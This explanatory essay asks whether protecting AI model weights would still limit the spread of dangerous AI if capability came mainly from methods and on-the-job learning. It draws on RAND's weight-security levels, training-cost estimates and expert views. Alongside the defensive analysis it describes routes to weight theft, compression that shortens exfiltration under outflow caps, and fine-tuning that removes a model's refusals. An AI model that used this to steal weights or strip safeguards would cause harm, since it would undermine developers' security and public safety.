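# Would guarding model weights still limit the spread of dangerous AI if capability came from methods and accumulated experience?

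## What weights, methods, data and memory each contribute to an AI system

Model weights are the numbers a neural network learns during training. A large language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, consists of a very long list of these numbers and a comparatively short program that uses them to compute a reply to incoming text. Anyone with both, and the computers to run them, can use the trained model. Much of the effort to keep dangerous AI from spreading therefore goes into preventing the theft of weights.

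Weights are only one part of a working AI system. Developers also need methods (the know-how of building and training models), data, and practice tasks on which a model learns by trial and reward. Once a model is in use, the system also includes the model's outputs, the software that gives it tools and, in some products, a memory that grows with use. All of these are information, which a thief can copy without taking the original. The remaining input, computing power or "compute", comes from physical chips, which nobody can copy over a network.

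### One model from start to finish

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report, describes in some detail how the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi built a family of models. The larger version, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, is a convenient example because it went through all the usual stages.

Developers start with an architecture, which specifies how many layers the network has, how they connect and how many weights each contains. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 1.02 trillion weights. Most of them belong to "experts", which are separate blocks within a layer. For each piece of text, a small component called the router picks 8 of a layer's 384 experts, so only about 42 billion weights are used at a time. Before training, the weights are random and the network produces gibberish.

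Pretraining, the first large training run on broad data, changes that. The network predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Xiaomi did this with 30 trillion tokens from web pages, books, academic papers and code, adding images, video and audio for the last tenth. The result is a base model, which has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of programming but tends to continue a text rather than carry out a request. The data stay with the developer, and nobody needs them to run the model because whatever the network learned from them is now in the weights.

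Developers of frontier models, meaning those among the most capable at a given date, now often add a middle stage of training on material closer to the model's later work. They have published little about how they assemble that material. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip company NVIDIA, is an exception. It compares a 30-billion-weight model with a version trained on a further 500 billion tokens, mostly records of software engineering such as whole code repositories and proposed changes with the discussion around them. Both versions then went through identical later training. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming problems in several languages, the version with the extra data solved 62.8 per cent, compared with 55.8 per cent for the other.

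In a smaller trial, the same team isolated the effect of step-by-step recordings of AI agents at work, which made up only 10 to 15 per cent of the training mix. An extra 100 billion tokens of training raised the score by 3.7 points when the mix included these recordings, compared with 1.2 points when it didn't. A fairly small and specific body of data can therefore account for most of a gain, at least on this benchmark.

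Post-training is the cheaper training that comes afterwards and shapes what the base model can do. It usually starts with worked examples for the model to imitate. Xiaomi kept that part short and put its effort into reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training program strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning requires two more assets, an environment and a grader. The environment is a set of tasks with tools and automatic scoring. A programming task, for example, might include a copy of a software project with a fault in it, a description of what needs fixing, and tests that run when the model has finished. The grader does the scoring, and is called a reward model if it is itself a trained model. At each step, Xiaomi's model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts per step. Over the whole run, which cost $2.6 million, the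 model's score on DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, rose from 58.4 to 72.6.

Training material of this kind can also be shared separately from the model it was used to train. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) describes a collection of up to 100,000 recorded agent runs, which its makers used to train Qwen3-32B, a model pretrained by Alibaba. They released the data and the procedure for producing it along with the finished models. They did not test how much of the result depended on Alibaba's pretraining, so it is hard to say how much the same data would help a weaker base model.

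Training produces a file of numbers, the model's weights. Xiaomi adapted its model to run at about four bits per weight, and at that precision a trillion weights take up roughly half a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external disk.

### What is added in use

Running a trained model to get outputs is called inference. The model only produces text by itself, so a developer who wants it to do things wraps it in a scaffold (also called a harness), which is software that gives it tools, memory and a working procedure. The simplest scaffolds in *MiMo-V2.6* have standing instructions, some tools, and rules for what to keep within the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. An AI agent is a model running in a loop inside a scaffold. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the result, and this repeats until the job is done.

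A system's outputs go to whoever is using it, and another developer can also train a model on them. Training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation. Xiaomi distilled a student of nine billion weights from its own models and published it for other researchers to use.

Agent memory is what an agent keeps from past work, outside its original training, and uses later. It may be a file of notes or a skill library, which is a collection of instructions or code the agent can reuse. Continual learning is the broader term for learning after release, whether by updating this kind of memory or by changing the weights. If the weights change, the experience is stored in the weights file, so anyone who copies the file gets the experience too.

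### Methods

Methods are used at every stage above, and they are the hardest asset to identify. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, defines an algorithmic insight as a technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for instance by making it more capable or cheaper to run. The study groups these insights by whether they apply to designing and training the base model, to post-training, or to running the finished model, and it places the know-how behind scaffolds in the last group. Its definition excludes datasets, weights and knowledge that is already public.

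Xiaomi's fix for its router is an example of a method. When the engineers let reinforcement learning adjust the router along with everything else, it began to send most of the text to a few experts. In the layer they monitored, the share of nearly idle experts rose from 0.5 to 22 per cent within 20 training steps. The engineers then left the router's own weights unchanged during that stage, and the share stayed near 1 per cent. Finding this fix took trial runs with a trillion-weight model, but it can be explained in a sentence. Other methods are much longer, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention training pipelines that run to tens of thousands of lines of code. The same method may exist at once as code, as an internal document and as knowledge held by the people who worked on it.

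Better methods can substitute for chips, up to a point. If a new technique reaches the same result with half the computation, a developer can do twice as much with its existing chips. Effective compute is computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it.

### How a coding agent's performance divides up

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix its billing software, which miscalculates a discount on some invoices. The weights let the agent read the code, guess where the fault lies and write a correction. The scaffold lets it open the files, run the program, see a test fail and try again. If the agent has worked there before, its memory may record that the tests only run once a certain database has started, or that the finance department rounds half-pennies in an unusual way.

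Without the memory, the agent has to find these things out again, which takes time and may lead to an error. There is no agent without the weights, but a model without a scaffold can still suggest a correction to code that somebody pastes in, although it can't check the correction.

Researchers can measure some of these contributions by changing one component while holding another fixed. Xiaomi's engineers tested a model at successive stages of reinforcement learning in three scaffolds not used in its training, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The average share of DeepSWE tasks solved on a single attempt rose from about 50 to 66 per cent. Because the scaffolds stayed the same, the gain came from changes in the weights. The scaffold also made some difference, as average scores differed noticeably between familiar and unfamiliar scaffolds, though the gap narrowed as training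 went on. Benchmarks of this type score an agent on separate, unrelated tasks, so they don't measure what memory contributes.

Such results don't translate into fixed percentages for each component, because the components depend on one another. Good tools, for example, do little for a model that cannot use them.

### Control points and five tests

A control point is an input or asset through which someone can limit access to a capability. The standard example is the material for a nuclear bomb. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, both are difficult to make, and inspectors can track them. Whether some part of an AI system could serve as a control point depends on five things.

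1. Is the asset needed for the capability? If people can get the same ability from an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may download), then locking up a private model with that ability keeps nothing from them.
2. Is it enough by itself? RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, counts two further things that a holder of stolen weights must have, compute for inference and knowledge of the architecture, and adds that the weights may give the architecture away. A stolen training recipe asks for much more, since the thief still has to do the training.
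3. Can its owner keep others away from it? This turns on how many employees need it for their daily work, what form it takes, and whether outsiders can infer it from the way the product behaves.
4. Would anyone notice a theft? The original stays where it was, so the owner has to catch the copying itself. Terabytes leaving a network may show up in its traffic records. A conversation at a conference leaves no such trace.
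5. How long does the protection last? It can run out because the field has moved on and the secret no longer matters, or because somebody else has arrived at the same thing independently.

An asset may meet one of these criteria but not another. Every AI model needs electricity, for example, but almost everyone has access to it.

### Non-proliferation, and from whom

The word "non-proliferation" also comes from nuclear policy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use it in *Superintelligence Strategy* for keeping AI that could serve as a weapon away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They worry most that AI could help such actors engineer a dangerous virus or attack critical infrastructure such as power grids. They propose tracking advanced chips, protecting the weights of the most advanced models, and having AI companies detect and block malicious use of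 their services. For rivalry between great powers, they instead propose deterrence through the threat of sabotage.

Non-proliferation here means keeping a dangerous capability from anyone who does not yet have it, including great powers, since discussions of weight theft usually cover them too. The goal is to contain the capability, so a particular file matters to the extent that it gives someone new that capability.

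How an asset does on the five tests depends a good deal on the attacker. RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and matches a level of protection to each class. The resulting levels are weight security levels (WSL1 to WSL5) for weights and insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) for methods.

A rival state or laboratory wants to lead, or at least not fall behind, and has its own chips, data and researchers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that for such a rival, a stolen method can in some respects be worth more than a stolen model, because the thief can use it in every model it trains afterwards. States can also spend the most on breaking in. RAND's highest class of operation involves roughly 1,000 specialists working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A rival company would ordinarily have far fewer resources, and RAND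 puts industrial espionage two classes lower.

That middle class, roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, also includes criminal hacking groups and well-funded terrorist organisations. A group that wants to do harm doesn't need the most advanced model. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, points out that a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its developer has released a better one. Such a group is also unlikely to have a research staff, so it needs something that works more or less as is.

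A person acting alone probably won't steal anything. RAND's lowest class of attacker is one person with a few days and $1,000, and most people on that budget would do better to use what is already public or on sale, such as an open-weight model, a subscription to a commercial one, or a technique posted online. Fine-tuning (a small amount of further training), scaffolding and clever prompting are also cheap, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single them out as ways an individual could make a public model more capable without the resources to train one.

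## Why guarding weights became the main lever: costly to train, cheap to copy

Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing, while copying the finished weights takes almost none. A simple ratio expresses the size of this gap:

cost of producing the weights ÷ (cost of taking them + cost of running them)

If stealing a model costs far less than training it, the expense of training keeps the model out of most people's hands only as long as nobody can steal the weights.

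### The ratio in numbers

Developers rarely publish what a training run costs, so the figures have to come from outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, cost $490 million. It multiplied 246 million hours of work on H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, by a rental price of about $2 per chip-hour. That much work is equivalent to 100,000 chips running for a little over 100 days. A second calculation, based on the purchase price of the chips and the cost of electricity, gives the same total. But both calculations depend on the same estimate of how much computing the run took, which Epoch AI had to infer from vague public statements by xAI.

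Earlier models cost less. In 2024, RAND cited $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from Stanford University's AI Index, which priced computing at cloud companies' rates. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) finds that this approach gives costs about twice as high on average as a more detailed one. The AI Index figures are probably too high, since developers usually own their chips or rent them on private terms. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the estimated cost of the most expensive run grew roughly tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026. Some strong models cost less. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 took "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, according to a company statement that Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog.

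The final training run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went on the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for work such as experiments, machine-generated training data and basic research. Final runs took about 23 per cent of the research computing budget at MiniMax and about 12 per cent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies.

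How much of this cost a thief saves depends on what the thief already has. Without the weights, someone starting from nothing would have to pay for the trial and error as well as the final training run, and would need the hardware to do both. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus, the xAI supercomputer on which Grok 4 was trained, used over $7 billion of hardware by June 2025. A competitor that already has the chips and knows what works could go straight to the final run, so stolen weights would save it closer to $490 million.

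The bottom of the ratio varies even more. Suppose a criminal group spends $1 million on the theft, the most that RAND allows for an operation of that class, and then has the model write a billion tokens, or about 750 million words. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which would make the bill less than $5,000. Newer models can be dearer. Big Technology's *What I Got Wrong About Meta’s Muse* gives the 2026 price of output from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as $50 per million tokens, or $50,000 for the billion, and that is a price to customers, which presumably includes some profit. Even at the higher figure, the group gets a $490 million model for $1.05 million, a ratio of about 470. (Running a stolen model for millions of users would take far more chips.)

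If the theft requires a top-priority state operation costing $1 billion, the ratio falls to about 0.5, and repeating the training run would be cheaper than stealing the weights. But $1 billion is the ceiling for such an operation, and RAND points out that states reuse tools and software flaws they have already paid for, so another break-in costs them much less than the first. The thief may also avoid paying for more than the final training run. If xAI divided its spending as OpenAI did in 2024, which is only a guess, the computing behind Grok 4 would have cost nearly $5 billion, and the ratio would be about 5.

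Security therefore works by making the weights harder to take, and it has to prevent even the first theft, because anyone who has the file can pass it on to others, who pay only for the copying. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

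### Why a large file helps the defender

A model with 1.05 trillion weights, about the size of Xiaomi's, fills a file of 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits, when each weight is stored as one byte (8 bits). A line that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second can transfer the file in 8,400 seconds, or about 2.3 hours.

A thief with free use of such a line could copy the weights in an afternoon. Defenders still value the file's size because they can make sure nobody has free use of the line. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture, but not a trillion numbers. The developer can keep the file on a few closely watched servers. Most people who work with the model never need to read the file, because they can send the model text, or even train it further, through software that doesn't let them copy the weights.

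The developer can also limit how much data leaves those servers, because a model's replies are tiny compared with its weights. Ten pages of text come to about 5,000 words, or roughly 30 kilobytes, so sending ten pages a day to each of a million users takes only about 30 gigabytes a day. If the developer caps the outflow at that rate, a thief needs 35 days to copy out the 1.05-terabyte file, even by using the entire allowance and leaving no capacity for replies to customers. A thief who uses only one per cent of the traffic to stay hidden needs almost ten years.

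The cap has to apply to each group of servers separately. A service with more than about 35 million such users sends out over a terabyte of text a day, so a single company-wide cap would achieve little. The cap also has to be looser wherever the model produces images, speech or video.

Slowing a thief down matters because it gives the defender more time to notice. In the simple model used in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), the defender has a fixed chance *p* of catching the thief each day, so a transfer that takes *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. With a 1 per cent daily chance of detection, a 35-day transfer succeeds about 70 per cent of the time, while a ten-year transfer almost never does.

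The same researchers show that a model's file size may be a weaker obstacle than it seems, because a thief can compress the weights much further than a company would. A company needs a model compressed for daily use to run well straight away, while a thief can repair the damage later with additional training. In their main experiment, the researchers compressed a model to 1.15 bits per weight and then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of its original training data. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 1.6 per cent. With that much compression, the terabyte in the example would shrink to about 150 gigabytes, and the 35 days to five.

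This experiment used a model of 1.5 billion weights, about 700 times smaller than the one in the example. Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models may compress even better, by a factor of 100 or more, but that figure seems to rest on how accurately they could reconstruct a larger model's weights, not on how well the reconstructed model performed. Still, a defender would be unwise to assume they are wrong, because a limit on outflow that seems strict enough to protect the full file may be far too loose to protect a compressed one.

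The security specialists RAND interviewed were already divided on such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to reconcile with normal business, while others thought they wouldn't work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

### Thirty-eight ways in, and five levels of defence

RAND concentrated its 2024 study on weights because they are valuable and looked easier to protect than the alternatives. Weights combine the results of the computing, the data and the methods, so anyone who can't steal them has to assemble all three again. By contrast, many employees need to know the architecture, and developers don't control much of the training data because it comes from public websites or commercial suppliers.

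The research team interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 "attack vectors", or steps that bring a thief closer to the weights, in nine categories. Several categories cover ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, breaking access controls, or finding a forgotten copy of the file on a less secure machine. Others involve going through a supplier, using eavesdropping equipment, or physically entering the building. Another covers recruiting or coercing people, through bribery, extortion or getting an agent hired. The last category is specific to AI and includes distillation, which doesn't require access to the file.

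The experts then estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack would be for each of five classes of attacker. For most attacks, they assumed the victim was an average technology company with only basic protection. The team used these scores to assign defences to five weight security levels, which the 2024 study calls SL1 to SL5. A defence against an attack belongs to the lowest level whose corresponding attacker could plausibly carry out that attack.

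| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WSL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| WSL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights kept only on servers, tracking of every copy, outside security reviews |
| WSL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists, disloyal employees | Dedicated machines, access only through software that hinders copying, two independent layers of security |
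| WSL4 | Most routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on outflow built into the hardware, weights encrypted even while in use, four independent layers |
| WSL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for storage, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The jump from WSL3 to WSL4 is especially large because at WSL4 a company can no longer trust ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably beyond criminals but feasible for states, so a company that prepares only for criminals could overlook them.

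These levels summarize expert opinion, and the experts agreed much more about the bottom of the scale than about the top. Some thought the WSL3 measures would be enough against anybody, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. RAND itself concluded that nobody could achieve WSL5 in 2024, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

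Employees who can read the weights might leak them. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Nevo imagines a laboratory that lets 50 people read the weights, and whose chief executive is 98 per cent sure that each is trustworthy. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, which leaves almost a two-thirds chance of a leak. The 98 per cent is an illustration and the calculation treats each person as an independent risk, but it explains why some of the experts wanted to cut access to a few dozen people at most. Others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The disagreement matters less when software lets employees use the weights without reading them, since far fewer people then need full access.

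### What is known about laboratories' security

Outsiders can't easily tell how far up this scale laboratories are. In 2024, many of RAND's experts believed that organisations in general had already adopted a good number of the measures, especially at the lower levels. Nevo was more worried about the underlying machine-learning infrastructure, which he told Rodriguez was "shockingly insecure", even compared with other software. Companies were rushing to market, their training software depended on a lot of outside code, and the software built into AI chips usually went unaudited.

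More recently, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had to describe its risks to investors when it filed for a stock market listing in 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the company warned that hackers could get at its proprietary data, including information about its models. It named states, state-sponsored groups and its own staff as possible attackers. It also described two of the human routes on RAND's list, in which someone takes a job under a false identity or pressures an employee to hand over data.

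Companies about to go public routinely disclose every risk they can think of, so the filing is not evidence that Anthropic's security is weak. It does indicate that the company regards the attackers behind WSL3 to WSL5 as a realistic threat. An outsider would need the results of independent break-in tests to judge whether its defences would hold against them. Laboratories are understandably reluctant to publish those results in full, because a detailed report would also help an attacker. The public record therefore doesn't show whether any laboratory in 2026 could keep its weights from a state determined to steal them.

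### How weights do on the five tests

Weights pass the first test only while no open-weight model offers the same capability, so the case for guarding them applies only to models that can do something dangerous that open-weight models can't.

For those models, weights come closer than any other single asset to being all a thief needs. The thief still needs chips, the architecture and some engineering skill, which Nevo calls "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. A company can monitor customers who use its model over the internet and cut off those who seem to be planning an attack, but it can't monitor a stolen copy running on someone else's computers. Nevo told Rodriguez that further training can also remove any refusals the developer trained into the model.

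Developers can probably keep criminals from getting the weights, though with considerable inconvenience, but it is doubtful that they can stop the most capable states. Weights are still easier to protect than methods, because few people need to read the file and a developer can protect it with special hardware.

A theft of weights may go unnoticed even though the file is large. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to Russian intelligence, the attackers corrupted the updates of widely used software, which gave them a way into 18,000 organisations. They explored more than 200 of these further, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. Nevo recounts that they went undetected for about 14 months and copied large amounts of data in that time. A terabyte of weights leaving a server with a capped connection should be easier to spot, but these attackers evaded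 some very well-funded defenders.

A developer can also prepare for a theft it fails to detect. Brown and colleagues tested forensic watermarks, hidden marks in the weights that let the owner recognise a stolen copy, and found them cheap and reasonably robust. A watermark helps establish where a leaked model came from, but it can't undo the leak.

Once a model's weights leak, protection is permanently lost. A dangerous model remains dangerous after better ones appear, even if it loses commercial value. Delaying a leak is still worthwhile if it gives others time to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws that the model could exploit.

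### What stolen weights reveal about methods

Weights and methods are not entirely separate, because anyone who steals the weights also learns something about how the developer built the model. The weights file consists of large tables of numbers whose dimensions indicate how many layers and experts the model has, although Nevo cautions that a thief can't always infer the exact architecture.

A thief may also learn something about how a model was trained, especially by taking more than one version. Xiaomi's engineers, for instance, left the router's weights unchanged during reinforcement learning. A thief with copies from before and after that stage could see that only the router's weights had stayed the same. The comparison wouldn't show why, or which other solutions the engineers had tried and rejected, though a skilled researcher might guess. The thief still wouldn't have the training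 data, the graders or the code.

This is a reason to guard weights more carefully, since a thief gets a working model and some of the methods behind it in one file, while someone who steals only the methods still has to pay for the training run. But even perfect protection for the file would block only one way the methods spread, because employees also take them to new jobs and publish them in papers.

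## The argument that a new paradigm would weaken weight security

The high cost of producing weights comes from one way of building AI, in which developers pretrain a large language model on human text and then improve it with reinforcement learning. Several well-known researchers expect a different approach, or "paradigm", to replace it. If the new approach is cheap to apply, or if AI systems learn most of their skills on the job, someone might get a dangerous capability without having the weights that developers guard.

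The argument has four premises:

1. The next large gains in capability will come from a new method, or from what systems learn in use, more than from larger pretraining runs.
2. Many actors could afford to apply the method once they knew it.
3. People can steal methods and accumulated experience, or arrive at them independently, without having the weights.
4. Guarding weights does not control what people can get without them.

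The last of these is true almost by definition. The other three are predictions, and how fully each must hold depends on the conclusion one wants to draw.

### Not enough, not the main lever, or useless

| Conclusion about weight security | Gains come from methods or use | Actors can afford the method | They can get it without the weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is not enough | Some dangerous ones do | At least one actor of concern can | That actor can |
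| It is not the main lever | Most do | A large share of the actors of concern can | Most of them can, and something else is easier to control |
| It is useless | Practically all do | Everyone who would otherwise steal weights can | All of them can |

Weight security would not be enough if a single rival state could use the method with its own chips and researchers, even if nobody else in the world could afford it.

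Whether weights are the most important thing to guard also depends on how well the alternatives can be guarded. Even if most dangerous capability came from methods, weights might still be the best thing to guard if nobody could keep a method secret for more than a few weeks. Shifting security effort from weights to methods would then achieve little.

Weight security is useless only if everyone who would steal weights could do just as well without them, so the second premise has to hold in full. Suppose a new method lets twenty companies and governments each build a dangerous model for $50 million. A criminal group with $1 million still couldn't afford to build one and would have to steal it, but it would now have twenty places to try. If each of the twenty had an independent 5 per cent chance of a leak in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 64 per cent. These figures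 are only illustrative. Weight security would still matter, but it would have to hold in all twenty places.

The conclusion becomes plausible once training a model costs less than stealing one. Epoch AI put the cost of training Grok 4 at $490 million, and RAND assumes a criminal operation has a budget of up to $1 million. Training costs would therefore have to fall about 500-fold before such a group had no reason to steal.

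### A simple idea that almost anyone could run

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, expects an even larger fall. Interviewed by Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, he argues that language models will level off before they become truly dangerous. He thinks the real threat will come from "brain-like AGI". (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI with the full breadth of human ability.)

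Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. He regards the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a fairly uniform learning algorithm that starts out knowing very little. A genome of about 25,000 genes has to specify the whole brain as well as the rest of the body. With that one brain design, which has evolved little since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, people invented farming, science and rockets. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core, that language models lack it, and that somebody will eventually find it.

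Byrnes also guesses that training such a system from scratch would take about a thousandth of the computing OpenAI used for GPT-4. GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so this system would take about 2 × 10²². If an H100 chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, training would take about 14,000 chip-hours, or $28,000 at the $2 an hour that Epoch AI used for Grok 4. Nobody would pay $1 million to steal weights they could train for $28,000. Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of actors around the world could do the training.

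He also thinks the idea would be hard to contain, because the researchers most likely to find it work on small experimental models and publish their results and code. Once the approach starts to look impressive, he expects superintelligence to follow after no more than about 30 person-years of further research, which would leave very little time to react.

Byrnes applies this mainly to regulation. He thinks knowing where the large data centres are and what they are running would help only slightly. He also thinks a deliberate slowdown would gain months at best, and only if one group were far ahead and kept its algorithm extremely secret. He doesn't present this as a case against weight security, but if he is right about the cost, the strongest conclusion holds for almost any attacker.

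Much of the argument therefore depends on a guess about computing. The brain shows that a physical system can learn this way, but not that people will find the algorithm soon (Byrnes said in 2025 that it would probably take 5 to 25 years) or that it will run cheaply on existing chips. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. If each took one byte to describe, the resulting file would be about a hundred times the size of a trillion-weight model, and far too big for the single gaming graphics card that Byrnes has in mind. This comparison is loose because nobody knows how much a connection contributes to what the brain computes, and the $28,000 figure is hard to rely on for the same reason.

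### Cheaper training of familiar models

A more modest version of the argument assumes that AI will still use today's neural networks, but that better methods will make a given capability affordable to many more people. This is already happening to some extent. Xiaomi's reinforcement learning run cost $2.6 million and considerably improved an already strong model. Someone with a comparable base model and the full recipe could try the same, although $2.6 million is still more than a criminal group in RAND's middle category of attackers can spend.

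Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), offers some support for this version. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies could count on more data and computing to give better models. He doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, and pretraining data is finite, so he expects companies to return to looking for new ideas.

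He points out that testing an idea may not take much hardware. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, ran on two graphics chips. No experiment in the original paper on the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, needed more than 64 of the chips available in 2017.

The transformer also gives good reason to doubt that a freely available idea makes capable models cheap to build. Its inventors published it in 2017, so anyone could use it, but only a few companies could afford to build the most capable models based on it. The AI Index estimated that the computing for GPT-4 cost $78 million. In the interview, Patel suggested that the transformer caught on because people kept validating it with more and more computing, and Sutskever agreed. Sutskever also accepts that more computing helps anyone who wants to build the best system.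 A compact idea may therefore be enough for a newcomer to start building models, but not enough to catch up with the leading companies.

The argument depends heavily on how efficiently a new method learns. In a reply to an essay by Patel (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates that a human brain performs perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, while the largest AI training runs would soon reach 10²⁷, over 3,000 times as many. At the same $2 an hour, a lifetime's worth of computing costs about $400,000. If an AI could learn as well as the best people with no more computing than they use, a well-funded criminal group could, in theory, afford to train one.

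Greenblatt, however, does not expect more efficient learning to be the first route to highly capable AI. He thinks developers will probably make up for inefficient learning by using huge numbers of practice tasks and a great deal of computing, and by training once and then running many copies. He also warns that efficient learning may need a lot of computing for each example. In either case, training would remain expensive and the finished weights would remain worth stealing. A newcomer would also need data and skilled staff, which the price of computing does not include.

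### Abilities learned on the job

The version of this argument with the most prominent supporters is based on AI learning from experience. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that a new generation of agents will become superhuman by learning mostly from their own experience. They argue that progress based on human data alone is slowing, according to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025). In a talk reported in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), Sutton showed a video of a baby crawling and examining toys to illustrate how people make new knowledge for themselves in a way that language models still can't.

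Silver and Sutton's argument is about learning, and they don't claim that it will be cheap. If anything, Sutton's earlier work suggests it will be expensive. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* links their essay to his "bitter lesson" of 2019, that the biggest advances have come from machines that learn with massive computing and little built-in human knowledge. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), a blog post, Silver has since left Google DeepMind to start a company, Ineffable Intelligence, whose first funding round was reportedly around $1 billion. SSI has raised $3 billion. Finding a method usually costs more than repeating it, so we can't infer from these sums what a follower would have to pay. But they do suggest that the founders expect to need a lot of computing hardware.

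Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, explains what is missing by comparing it to teaching the saxophone. In his example, each student gets one attempt and then leaves, and the next has to play from written notes on what the last one did wrong. No student would get very far, however good the notes became. People have to teach a language model in more or less this way, because it loses whatever it picks up during a session unless something saves it. Patel found that even a coding agent that summarised its own work would sometimes undo a hard-won improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it.

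If developers solve this, he expects a sudden jump in the value of AI. Copies of one model could work in thousands of different jobs and pool what they learned, which people can't do. He thinks such a model might in effect become superintelligent without further improvement to its algorithms.

In the interview, Sutskever similarly describes a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows very little but is eager to learn, and who then becomes a programmer or a doctor. This comparison points to a weakness in the argument against weight security, because someone who steals only the learning algorithm gets a system that hasn't yet learned a profession. To turn it into the equivalent of a doctor, they would have to find work for it, pay for the computing, and wait. Sutskever expects this to keep companies specialized in different fields even when they all have good learners, because a company that has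 fallen behind in some field won't want to spend a fortune learning what its rival already knows.

Accumulated experience would therefore be a lot like weights, hard to build up and easy to copy. What the owner has to guard depends on where the system stores it. Another reply to Patel's essay, from one of the writers of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, suggested that developers might start crudely, by fine-tuning the model on data from real jobs every week and later every day. The experience would then be in the weights, making them more important to guard. If the experience were kept in a separate memory, the owner would have to protect that as well. Weight security would then be insufficient but not useless, since the memory may be of little use to someone without the model.

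### Evidence from language models up to autumn 2026

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also supports the first premise, that the next large gains will come from somewhere other than larger pretraining runs. *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, 2026) quotes him as saying that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He could be right about that even if a replacement were expensive and easy to keep secret, so his view by itself gives no reason to stop guarding weights.

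Language models have not levelled off yet. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. The best score rose from 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The rate of increase was about 12 points a year between o1 and GPT-5, and about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

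ARC-AGI-3 is perhaps a more informative test, because it puts a system into unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules it must work out. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5 per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September, using its standard scaffold. This is at least some evidence against the view that language models can't cope with new situations.

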